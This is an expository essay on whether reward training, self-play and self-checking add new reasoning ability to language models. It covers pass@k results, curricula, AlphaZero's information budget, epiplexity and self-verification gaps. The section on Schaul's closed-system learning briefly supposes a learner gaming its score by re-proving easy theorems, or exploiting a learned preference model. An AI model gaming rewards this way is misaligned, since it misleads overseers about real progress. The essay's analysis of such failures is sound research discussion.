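A group of attempts that all fail adds nothing to a policy-gradient update, so the model can't learn from a problem until one of its attempts succeeds. The probability that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 contains a success about 0.16 per cent of the time, or once in 625 groups. A training run that comes back to the problem ten times will most likely never reward it. At a success rate of 1 in 100, the figure is 15 per cent.

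So a model learns least from the problems it most needs to learn. Training on easier problems can help, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. A model that earns rewards for checking its arithmetic on easy problems may start checking it on hard ones too. If this raises its success rate on a hard problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, it begins to earn rewards on that problem as well. Right-or-wrong rewards alone could teach a model to solve harder problems this way, but the falling pass@256 scores above suggest that this doesn't happen reliably.

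### Impossible, or only out of reach

A language model gives every token some probability, so in principle it could write any solution. Saying that the base model "can't" solve a problem therefore has to mean that it can't within some number of attempts. A model can also fail many times in a row without its success rate being tiny. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 consecutive failures are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a success rate as high as 1.2 per cent. For 1,024 failures, the same formula gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent.

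Some solutions have a probability of exactly zero under test conditions, because the sampling program discards unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a combined probability of 95 per cent. If a solution depends on a token outside that set, no number of attempts will produce it. Their temperature setting of 0.6 also favoured likely tokens. It makes a token that was 100 times less likely than another about 2,150 times less likely. Both settings narrow what a model can produce, so its full range may be wider than the test shows.

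In mathematics the answer follows from the problem, so a solution can be new to the model only in the computational sense, and whether it counts as new depends on how many attempts are allowed. A solution that turns up once in 10,000 attempts will probably not appear in 100 attempts but almost certainly will in 100,000. Pass@k sets the number of attempts at k, and the right k depends on the use. A user who wants one answer cares about k = 1, while k = 1,024 may be a better guide for someone with a reliable checking program and plenty of computing time.

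Large values of k also give the base model information from the answer key. At k = 256, the test counts a problem as solved if at least one of 256 attempts is right, even if the model can't identify which one. Picking out a correct attempt takes up to log₂ 256 = 8 bits, which the answer key supplies. A trained model that succeeds on its first attempt doesn't need those bits. So even if rewards add no new solutions, they can teach the model to make a choice that would otherwise require an outside check on every problem.

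### Lucky answers

A model can reach the right final answer through wrong reasoning, and this becomes more likely as the number of attempts, k, grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, suspect that when base models succeed only after many attempts, they are often guessing in this way. If they are right, a test that also required correct reasoning would favour the trained models. They also cite another group's trained model, which kept its lead over the base model on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6 as the number of attempts grew.

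Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved. On the school-level test, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6 for the trained model. They also removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems as too easy to guess, because the base model got them right without written reasoning in some attempts (above zero but below about 5 per cent). The curves still followed much the same pattern.

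Judging the reasoning can be difficult. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct concerns a town where residents own up to four kinds of item. After two failed starts, the model sets up the right equation. It then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, and it writes 805 where it needs 905. The two errors cancel, and it reaches the correct answer, 73. Whether this solution counts as correct reasoning depends on how strict the marker is.

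Programming problems are a better check, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in programming as in mathematics. Lucky answers probably explain some of the base models' success at large k, but not the whole pattern.

### Skills built from simpler skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that rewards teach something new, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Their task is to predict what a function does to a string of letters. The model first learns single functions and is then trained with rewards on combinations of them. For example, if g doubles the last letter and f reverses the string, then f(g(abc)) is ccba.

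The ability to combine functions carried over to a second task, where the model already had the simple skills but had never earned rewards for combined problems. Yuan and colleagues report that next-token training on the same data produced neither the new skill nor the transfer, so the gain seems to come from learning by reward. The outside contribution was the choice of problems, which made combining functions the way to earn rewards.

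The choice of training tasks matters a great deal. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained with rewards on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 per cent on each, but mostly failed when a problem needed two of the skills together. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly finds that training on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks, though training on combined tasks also improves the single skills.

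Even rewards on combined problems can fail to improve a model. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model earns rewards on chains of calculations in a finite number system, each three to five parts long. The rewards brought large improvements if the model's earlier training included worked examples of two-part chains, but none if it didn't, even though the model could do each part separately. The paper describes this as in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues.

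The need for a first success could explain both results. A model that consistently works through a chain, and gets each part right 90 per cent of the time, solves a five-part chain in 59 per cent of its attempts, so it is rewarded often. A model that hardly ever starts a chain is almost never rewarded, however good it is at the parts. The model in the string experiment may have managed an occasional combination from the start, while the one in the chain experiment needed two-part examples to get that far. If so, rewards can greatly improve an ability only if the model already shows it occasionally.

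### Longer training, curricula and worked examples

Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and others, as evidence that longer and carefully controlled reward training can expand what a model can solve. Longer training adds verdicts and computation but no worked solutions, so such a gain would count in favour of rewards. Length alone can't explain it, though, because pass@256 kept falling through 450 steps in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

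Cai and colleagues get their own gain from a three-round curriculum. In each round, the student model makes three sets of 256 attempts at each of about 1,950 problems, to show which ones it can solve and how easily. A teacher model then writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems at or just beyond the edge of the student's ability. The student learns to imitate these solutions, then goes through ordinary reward training on problems in a chosen range of difficulty.

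Curriculum training raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, averaged over five models and three tests, while ordinary reward training lowered it by half a point. The curriculum models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts. The final total of unsolved cases was 350, so the curriculum models must also have failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

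This is good evidence that training can extend what a model can solve, but weak evidence that rewards caused the improvement. Over three rounds, each model imitated 60 to 103 of the teacher's solutions. If a solution runs to 1,000 tokens and carries about 1 bit per token, the model received 60,000 to 103,000 bits of outside text about the problems it couldn't solve. Cai and colleagues report no run that used only the teacher's solutions or only the choice of difficulty, so how much each contributed is unknown.

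The starting scores are also strangely low. One of the five models had already learned from a much stronger reasoning model, yet it solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 17 per cent within 256 attempts. A tight limit on answer length would produce scores like these, and training could then raise pass@256 by making solutions shorter. This could also explain the paper's best result for plain rewards. Qwen3-8B's score at 256 attempts on AIME 2025 rose from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent with plain rewards, a larger gain than it made with the curriculum.

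Worked examples can also help without direct imitation. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, placed two solved examples in front of some of the training problems. Half of the problems had examples at the start, and the share fell steadily to zero by the end. In the tests, the trained models worked without examples. Sorting words and writing programs in Q, a terse language used in finance, showed large gains:

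| Model | Word sorting | Q programs |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Before reward training, with examples in the prompt | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| After training on rewards alone | 53.3% | 5.0% |
| After training on rewards with examples | 75.7% | 26.3% |

Neither the examples nor the reward training is enough alone. Examples without reward training hardly help, which rules out the idea that the model only needed reminding. But examples make early successes more common, which gives the rewards something to reinforce. The difference between the last two rows is due to the examples, which came from outside the model. GPT-5.2 wrote the reasoning for the word-sorting examples, and the Q examples were verified programs from an existing dataset.

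Examples can also lower the success rate. On a number-sequence puzzle, starting with examples on every problem gave a success rate of 23 per cent, starting with them on half the problems gave 31 per cent, and using none gave 26 per cent. With a different reward-training method, examples cut the success rate on matrix problems from 8.7 to 1.7 per cent.

Agashe and colleagues measured only single-attempt success, so their results don't show whether the untrained models could have solved the same problems in hundreds of attempts. This is at least doubtful for Q, where the untrained model produced valid code only 3 per cent of the time and, in five attempts at each of 136 problems, never wrote a program that passed all the tests.

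### How training loses solutions

Rewards should never make a correct solution less likely if the model could make every possible attempt and learn from the exact averages. In practice it learns from small groups of attempts, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that this is why models lose correct solutions.

A base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. During training, 85 per cent of groups of 16 attempts contain no success and so give no signal about this problem. Meanwhile, the rewards for other problems keep changing the shared parameters, usually towards whatever the model already does most often. If this drift cuts the success rate to 1 in 2,000 before any group contains a success, the chance of a success in 256 attempts falls to 12 per cent. The model then appears unable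 to solve the problem, even though no reward ever penalised the right solution.

Zhou's remedy sorts problems by whether the base model solves them at least once in eight attempts. Reward training goes ahead as usual on those it solves. On the rest, training penalises the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. The penalty can help the model keep solutions it rarely finds, but it can't create new ones.

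The argument is plausible, and it fits the four AIME problems that Yue and colleagues' trained model lost. Zhou's own measurements are much less convincing. His scores for the base model and one training run match, to the decimal, those Yue and colleagues had published for the same tests at both 1 and 256 attempts, though he describes a run of a different length. He also counts 654 lost problems in the group with rare solutions but only 201 among all problems. Until someone repeats the experiment, only the arithmetic and the earlier results support the mechanism.

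Loss of variety explains only part of the base models' lead at large k. Training makes a model's attempts more alike, so Yue and colleagues raised the trained models' sampling temperature until their output was as varied as the base models'. The trained models did slightly better at large k, but the base models still beat them. Random variation can't easily bring back a solution whose probability has fallen close to zero.

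### The largest models

No developer of a leading 2026 model appears to have published pass@k curves comparing the model with its base model. Outsiders can't make this comparison unless the developer also releases the base model. The largest model Yue and colleagues compared had 32 billion parameters, and the experiments with curricula and worked examples used models with 3 to 8 billion.

A leading model's success on very hard problems doesn't show that rewards created the ability, because its training may also have included worked solutions or text from stronger models. Nor do the results from small models show that rewards can't create it. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that training on a larger scale, or with many rounds of interaction with an environment, might exceed the base model's limits. A model that runs programs and reads the error messages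 receives information that its base model doesn't get when it answers in one go. A fair comparison would give the base model the same tools and number of attempts.

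## Self-play and simple rules: what computation can produce without outside data

In the training described so far, an answer key or a teacher supplied the feedback. AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues published in 2018, had neither. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and reached superhuman strength without seeing any human games. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short, yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. The network contains a lot of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, and it is hard to say where that information came from.

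### How search trains the network

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move, a search explores hundreds of continuations, using the network to choose which ones to follow and to judge the positions they lead to. The program then plays one of the moves the search explored most. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result.

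The result of a game (win, draw or loss) carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The search adds much more information. If the network assigns equal probability to 30 legal moves and the search puts all the probability on one of them, the KL divergence between the two is log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. At that rate, a game of 80 moves can supply nearly 400 bits of correction. This resembles distillation from a teacher that scores every token, except that the teacher is the same network with more computation.

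None of those bits come from outside. The only outside sources are the rules and the people who designed the algorithm, and the program has all the rules from the start. The rules determine who wins every possible game, so the result of a game gives AlphaZero no new information in the Shannon sense. The result is new only in the computational sense, because the program couldn't have worked out the consequences of the rules without playing.

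### The conservation argument

Anyone with the rules, the algorithm, the seed of the random number generator and the number of training steps could rerun the training and get the same network. So

K(network) ≤ K(rules) + K(algorithm) + K(seed) + K(steps) + c

Suppose the algorithm takes 100 kilobytes of code, the seed takes 32 bytes, and training runs for a million steps, a number that takes 20 bits to write. The right-hand side is then barely over 100 kilobytes. A network with 20 million 16-bit parameters takes up 40 megabytes, about 400 times as much, but its Kolmogorov complexity can't exceed the right-hand side. Doubling the number of steps raises that limit by only about one bit.

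In practice, thousands of processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, which could change the network slightly. Reproducing the network exactly would then also require a record of that order. But the order has nothing to do with chess, so it can't explain why the network plays well.

The same argument applies to a program that rewrites itself. If each version produces the next without outside input, the original program and the number n are enough to reconstruct version n, so the Kolmogorov complexity rises by only about log₂ n bits. A program that rewrote itself every second for a thousand years would gain about 35 bits, plus a small overhead. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression, has used this reasoning to argue that self-improving programs gain knowledge very slowly. Yudkowsky replied to such arguments in his 2008 post *Complexity and Intelligence*,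 disputing that a limit on complexity implies a limit on intelligence.

Chess shows why that step fails. A program containing only the rules and a few lines of code can play perfectly by trying every continuation to the end of the game and working backwards from the results, a method called minimax. The best possible player therefore has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the limit calculated above for AlphaZero. But minimax's running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. Because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, it can't distinguish an improvement in play from a change in style.

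The conservation argument does rule out some kinds of learning. No amount of self-play could teach AlphaZero which opening a particular grandmaster prefers, because the rules of chess don't determine it.

### Structure and randomness under a time limit

Finzi and colleagues replace the unlimited observer with one that has a computing budget of T steps. They consider every program P that can assign a probability to any possible dataset, and draw samples from the same distribution, within that budget. For data X, they choose the program P* that minimises

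|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to write out the data with the program's help. The two parts of the minimum are

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))]

S_T, the epiplexity, is the structure that the observer can use. H_T, the time-bounded entropy, is what still looks random to that observer.

For example, suppose the data consist of 1,000 fair coin tosses followed by an exact copy of them. A program that treats every bit as a new toss needs 2,000 bits for the data. If an instruction to copy the first half adds 100 bits to the program, the total falls to about 1,100 bits, of which roughly 100 are structure and 1,000 are entropy.

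Pseudorandom generators show that computation can increase time-bounded entropy, because their output looks almost completely random to a polynomial-time observer even though a short key determines it. Suppose a fast program could save t bits on some of the generator's n-bit outputs by giving each of them a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can have a probability that high, and a truly random n-bit string is one of them at most once in 2ᵗ cases. If the generator's outputs were among them noticeably more often, the program would provide a fast test for telling those outputs from random strings, but by definition no such test exists for a secure generator.

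The epiplexity of the same output is close to a small constant, so this long string of random-looking bits contains almost nothing to learn. To explain AlphaZero, Finzi and colleagues need a case in which computation produces structure, and they rely on experiments to show one.

### Three rules on a row of cells

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information the networks absorb. The simpler of their two methods adds up how far the loss on each new token exceeds the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 3 over 1,000 tokens, the excess averages 1 bit per token, so the estimate is 1,000 bits. The more rigorous method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and adds up the KL divergence between them at each step. The simpler method's estimate is typically several times larger, but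 the two methods rank datasets in mostly the same order by how much structure they contain.

The data came from elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. All cells update at once, each based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 possible rules. The researchers took rows of 64 cells, applied one rule 48 times, and trained networks to predict the final row from the first. For each of three rules, they estimated the information in a test set of 100 million output tokens.

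Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 updates the pattern has moved 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, and both the epiplexity and the entropy were low. Under rule 30, the networks made no progress, so the entropy was as high as possible and there was no measurable structure. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in partly predictable ways. The loss on this data kept falling slowly as the networks used more computing, and the epiplexity was high. The three datasets came from programs of almost the same length and took the same number of updates to produce.

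In a related experiment, networks had to learn a procedure that the program producing the data never used. The researchers applied rule 30 four times to rows of 32 cells, but hid up to five cells of the first row from the network. With five cells hidden, there are 32 possible first rows. The networks eventually predicted as well as possible without seeing the hidden cells, apparently by considering every possible first row and eliminating those that didn't match the output so far. The computing needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, and the measured epiplexity grew too. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who compares this kind of task to predicting the culprit's name in a murder mystery. The author can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues, but a reader has to work backwards from the clues.

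These results depend heavily on the type of observer. An ordinary program can apply rule 30 to 64 cells 48 times with only 3,072 cell updates, and even the smallest network in the experiment does far more arithmetic than that per prediction. The formal definition allows any program within the computing budget, so the final row should have almost no entropy given the first, and almost no epiplexity. The measured entropy reflects what these networks could learn to do, not what was possible in their computing time. Finzi and colleagues list the restriction to one type of network as a source of error and expect such errors to be small in most cases, but for rule 30 the restriction reverses the result.

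Their experiment with a different kind of network supports this reading. They applied rule 54 for 64 steps and compared networks that predicted only the final row with networks that also wrote out 15 intermediate rows, one every four steps. With little computing, direct prediction did better, and its epiplexity rose as the network learned more of the travelling patterns. With enough computing, the step-by-step network suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped, probably because the network had learned the simple rule. More computing can therefore reduce the amount of structure an observer needs.

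### The same chess games in two orders

In Shannon's theory, the total information in two pieces of data doesn't depend on which is observed first, but for an observer with limited time, it can. Finzi and colleagues prove this for one-way functions and illustrate it with rule 30, a simple rule that repeatedly updates a row of cells. Neural networks could learn to predict the row eight steps later almost perfectly, but did much worse at recovering the starting row from the later one.

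The next experiment was less artificial and used human chess games from the website Lichess. One version of the dataset listed the moves and then the final position, which anyone can work out by replaying the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to predict moves that would lead to it. The networks had between 1 million and 160 million parameters, and the teacher networks trained on 5 billion characters. The position-first version had higher entropy and epiplexity when there was enough compute, but the two versions did not differ when there was little.

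To test whether the additional structure was useful, the researchers further trained networks with 10 million parameters on 50,000 examples of a new task. The network that had seen positions first was clearly better at judging which side had the advantage, a task with nine possible answers. But the two networks were equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles. Higher epiplexity means that a network has learned more, but what it has learned may not help with a given task.

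### Why both sides can be right

The conservation argument and epiplexity give different answers about AlphaZero because they allow the observer different amounts of computing. An observer with a few seconds per move can't rerun the training, so it needs the network, which takes up megabytes. An observer with thousands of hours on specialised chips needs only the rules, the training algorithm and the seed, perhaps 100 kilobytes in total. An observer with unlimited time can use minimax, which is shorter still. The shortest useful description of strong play therefore gets shorter as the observer can do more computing. Self-play does a large amount of computing once and stores the results in a network that can choose later moves quickly.

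We can't tell from this explanation how much structure AlphaZero learned. Finzi and colleagues did not measure its epiplexity, and the number of parameters shows only the network's capacity.

Finzi and colleagues' proven result about structure is also modest. If one-way functions exist, some datasets have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their size. Going from a million bits to a billion raises this guaranteed minimum by only half, whereas in estimates for ordinary text, ten times as much data contains about five times as much structure. The theorem also doesn't show that a short program can produce more structure than it contains, because the program that generates the data in the proof includes a secret key much longer than the guaranteed structure. Finzi and colleagues think such a gain is likely to be possible, but their evidence is experimental.

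### What a closed system needs

Board games suit self-play because their rules always identify the winner correctly. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks what a closed system, which receives nothing from outside while it runs, would need to keep improving. He imagines an observer outside the system who judges the learner's performance. These judgements can't reach the learner, so it has to rely on a substitute inside the system, such as a reward program.

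Schaul's conditions concern feedback, coverage and scale. The feedback must carry enough information and must keep matching what the observer wants. The learner's experience must cover everything the observer cares about. The learner also needs enough memory and computing time.

AlphaZero's feedback meets the condition as long as the observer wants the program to win. Coverage is less certain, because self-play reaches only the positions that the program's own moves lead to. Accurate feedback doesn't solve this problem, because it can rank a good strategy above a bad one only after the learner has tried both.

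Schaul's main example is a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. It contains a learner that writes proofs, a program that checks them, a list of theorems and conjectures, and a growing collection of intermediate results. The learner earns a point for each new verified proof of a statement on the list. Over time it might build up enough useful intermediate results to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

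The proof checker guarantees that every point comes from a valid proof, but not that earning points moves the learner towards the observer's goal. If a second proof of an easy theorem also earns a point, the learner could score well by proving easy theorems in slightly different ways, and the system could fail the feedback condition even with a perfect checker.

The condition is harder to meet for systems that learn through language in general, and Schaul finds no current method of training language models that meets it. Predicting text can't take a model beyond the text it was trained on. Human preferences come from outside, so a system that uses them isn't closed. A learned model of those preferences can run inside the system, but the learner may find answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Schaul proposes many narrow language games, such as debates or negotiations, each with its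 own scoring rule. A reliable score is easier to design for one game than for all uses of language, and a separate judge could drop unhelpful games.

In a position paper without experiments, Schaul argues that a system meeting all the conditions could master any capability. The paper mostly sets aside the condition on scale because computing power may keep growing, but limited computing power can stop a bounded learner even when the other conditions are met. For example, a program searching for perfect play in chess has flawless feedback and a method that covers every position, but no computer can finish the search. The claim also can't extend to facts that the system's starting contents leave open, such as the result of next year's election, because no feedback computed inside the system could reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

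### Self-revision and real gains

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, distinguishes three things: whether an agent is free to revise itself, whether its performance improves, and whether the range of problems it could solve in principle grows. A program that repeatedly rewrites itself may appear to be steadily gaining abilities even if only the first is true.

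To define that range, let A be whatever resource the agent can consult, such as a database. C(A) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some program with access to A can always answer correctly, given unlimited time and memory. Lu proves that self-revision never takes an agent outside C(A), even if the agent also rewrites its own revision procedure. This is because one fixed program can simulate the entire process, including every rewrite, and so solve any problem the process solves. For example, no sequence of rewrites can produce a program that correctly decides whether any given program will stop. Only access to an additional resource can enlarge the set, and a fixed, finite list of training answers isn't enough, because a program in C(A) could simply include the list.

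We can infer even less about practical improvement from this theorem than from the conservation argument. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a program that plays perfectly exists from the start, and by this measure AlphaZero gained nothing. Lu acknowledges that an agent can keep getting faster and more accurate without leaving C(A), for example by storing more and more answers it has already worked out.

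Lu's paper is more informative about when a learner can do without its teacher. Suppose a hidden rule uses some of the last three binary digits of a number and gives "yes" if an odd number of them are ones. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, and the teacher answers no, yes and yes. These answers fit both a rule that uses the last two digits and a rule that uses only the third digit from the end. The answer for 6 added no information because it followed from the other two. Asking about 1 instead would have identified the rule, and the learner could then have answered every future question alone.

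The learner can determine that it has finished only because the kind of rule is known in advance. Lu proves that no general method can take arbitrary programs, even just two, and work out which questions would be enough to tell them apart. The programs might behave identically on every input tried so far and differ on a later one.

Lu also tested whether it helps a learner to revise its own method of choosing questions. The hidden rule used 12 digits, and every method needed exactly 12 answers to identify it. The methods differed in how soon the learner could be certain about the most common inputs. Halfway through the experiment, Lu changed which inputs were common. After the change, the self-revising method was certain about an average of 50 per cent of inputs while still learning, compared with 9 per cent for a method that never changed. But a simple method that chose the most useful question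 for the current sample reached 53 per cent, in about a ninth of the time.

Self-revision therefore helped, but in this experiment an ordinary algorithm did better and used fewer resources. The experiment is small and artificial, so it can't show how more capable systems would compare. It does show that a learner can revise itself without improving. Before the inputs changed, the learner accepted edits that raised its score on sample inputs, but its true coverage was exactly the same as that of the method that never changed.

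## A model's own check compared with an outside check

A language model can grade its own answers, but unlike AlphaZero, it usually has no rules that determine which ones are right. Its grading helps only if the grades distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and a checker accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. That leaves 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82 per cent of the accepted answers are right. A checker that accepts both kinds at the same rate, say 70 per cent, leaves 42 right answers and 28 wrong ones, so the share that are right stays at 60 per cent.

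When a checker accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by the ratio of the checker's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Those odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The first checker's ratio is 90/30 = 3, which raises the odds to 4.5, a probability of 82 per cent. A much stricter checker that accepts 9 per cent of right answers and 3 per cent of wrong ones also reaches 82 per cent, but it rejects most of the right answers. The mutual information between the first checker's verdict and the correctness of the answer is 0.29 bits, compared with 0.97 bits for a perfect checker and zero for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

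### How a model can gain from its own verdicts

A model computes its verdict from the problem, the answer and its own parameters. By the data processing inequality, the verdict adds no Shannon information about the correct answer beyond what those inputs contain. The 0.29 bits measure the information it gives someone who sees nothing else. The verdict may still help a model with limited computation, because the model hasn't worked out everything its parameters imply, and judging an answer may take less work than producing one.

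Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study the simplest self-check, the probability the model assigns to a complete answer. This probability is easy to compute for any given answer, but finding the answer with the highest probability is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it quickly for every model.

Suppose a model starts its answer with the token A 60 per cent of the time and with B 40 per cent of the time. After A, it has ten equally likely ways to continue. After B, it continues in one particular way 90 per cent of the time. The most probable answer starts with B and has a probability of 0.36, while each answer that starts with A has a probability of only 0.06. *Greedy decoding*, which picks the likeliest token at every step, starts with A and misses the most probable answer. A model that writes ten answers and keeps the most probable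 one finds it 99 per cent of the time. If the model then trains on the answers it kept, it can learn to give them at the first attempt, so it needs the search only during training instead of on every problem.

Huang and colleagues had models write 50 answers and keep the most probable one. This was more accurate than taking a single random answer for every model and task they tried, but results were mixed when compared with greedy decoding. Training Phi3.5-Mini, a small model, on the selected answers raised its accuracy over its greedy decoding by 19 per cent on competition mathematics, 12 per cent on logic questions and 2 per cent on school mathematics. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers tried several training settings and reported the best point in each run.

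Probability is also an imperfect guide to correctness. On school mathematics, choosing GPT-3.5's most probable answer favoured short answers that left out the reasoning, which lowered accuracy. The method also works only if the best answer is among the samples. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of that answer, so a self-check is little use for answers that the model almost never writes.

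*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better models are at judging answers than at producing them. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem, judged each answer once and discarded those it rated poorly. The *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all of them. In the example with 100 answers, the gap is 22 points.

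The gaps in mathematics were much smaller. Qwen2-72B, a 72-billion-parameter base model, gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points from each of three ways of judging its answers. It gained 3.7 points by keeping only the answers that passed all three, so the checks must have caught partly different errors. The gap, as a share of the possible improvement, grew with the computing used to train the model on text, at least when the model reasoned in writing before giving a score.

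Song and colleagues also tested different judges on answers written by the same model. The gap grew with the amount of computing used to train the judge. When they kept the judge the same and used stronger models to write the answers, the gap shrank, because stronger models make errors that are harder to spot. When a model judges its own work, both effects occur together as it improves.

### Where self-checking fails

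Self-checking had almost no effect on accuracy on factual questions. Qwen2 models answered up to 41 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly, and using their own checks to filter the answers changed accuracy by less than a percentage point at every model size. If a model never learned who wrote a song, recognising the right name is no easier for it than recalling it.

A model can also fail at checking that is easy in theory. Checking a completed sudoku only requires looking for repeated digits in each row, column and block, while solving large sudokus is NP-hard. Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid. Self-checking raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 9 to 26 per cent, a bigger gain than in mathematics, but the smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing. The researchers suspect that the models' training text contained plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus.

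Very small models gained nothing in mathematics either, under nearly every method of judging. Models of all sizes also overrated their own answers, most often giving them a 10 on a scale from 1 to 10.

### Training on unchecked and checked answers

If a model trains on all 100 of its answers, 60 of them right, the training doesn't favour the right ones. Chance can then make the model worse. A correct solution that the model writes once in 100 attempts on average has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from a sample of 100, and later rounds of the same training have nothing to restore it from. Rare gene variants disappear from small populations in the same way when selection doesn't favour them. Song and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 in which models that trained on their own output got worse, and a 2024 study in which a reliable checker helped to prevent this.

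A model's own check helps for only a few rounds of training. Song and colleagues had Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters repeatedly answer school mathematics problems, filter the answers by their own checks and train on what was left. The difference in accuracy between the filtered answers and all the answers fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. Part of the first round's gain in the two smaller models came from learning the required answer format.

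The gap may close because the only errors left are ones the model's own checker accepts. Suppose the checker always accepts the same few kinds of wrong answer. After one round of training, the model gives 82 right answers and 18 wrong ones, all of those kinds. Filtering again with the same checker removes none of the 18. An outside checker that makes different mistakes could still catch some.

The share of problems the models solved at least once in many attempts also fell from round to round. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise correct answers they rarely gave, and settled on wrong ones.

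A model can learn from its own answers when it has a reliable outside check. In a Stanford student project, *When Does Execution Feedback Transfer?*, Yao (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program checked the model's solutions, and the model trained on successful second attempts. Its first-attempt success rate rose from 8.6 to 16.8 per cent, but its chance of at least one success in eight attempts hardly changed (40.8 per cent before and 40.6 after), which matches the usual result of training on right-or-wrong rewards.

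### Telling the model what is wrong

A written comment, unlike a right-or-wrong verdict, can locate the error and explain how to fix it. At about 1 bit per token, a 50-token comment carries around 50 bits, although many of those bits may concern wording that doesn't matter.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, kept the learner and the task the same and varied how much the feedback revealed. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly in programming and mathematics, and had another model insert small faults. For example, an instruction to delete inactive users from a database became an instruction to delete all users. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without feedback. A third model judged whether they had fixed the fault. The percentages are the shares of faults fixed:

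| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That there is a fault | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the fault is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from a smaller sample. For Qwen3-8B, the paper's text gives lower figures than this table (42.7 per cent without feedback and 77.9 per cent with the full correction), but the gain is similar.

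Gemini 3 Flash fixed most faults on its own, so most of the feedback was not new to it in either sense. Qwen3-8B gained much more from the same messages because it could work out less for itself.

The researchers next asked whether models recognise a repair they couldn't have made. They selected the 205 cases in which Gemini 3 Flash fixed the fault with feedback but not without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the revisions made with and without feedback, but didn't see the feedback itself. It preferred the corrected revision only 55 per cent of the time, and otherwise chose the faulty one or called a tie. Gemini 3 Flash did equally badly when it judged its own revisions.

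To separate the difficulty of judging from the quality of the writing, a further test had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only one had fixed the fault. Gemini chose correctly in 88 per cent of cases where it could have fixed the fault itself, and in 72 per cent of cases where it had needed feedback to do so. The 72 per cent is well above chance, so judging was still easier than producing, but Gemini tended to fail at both on the same problems.

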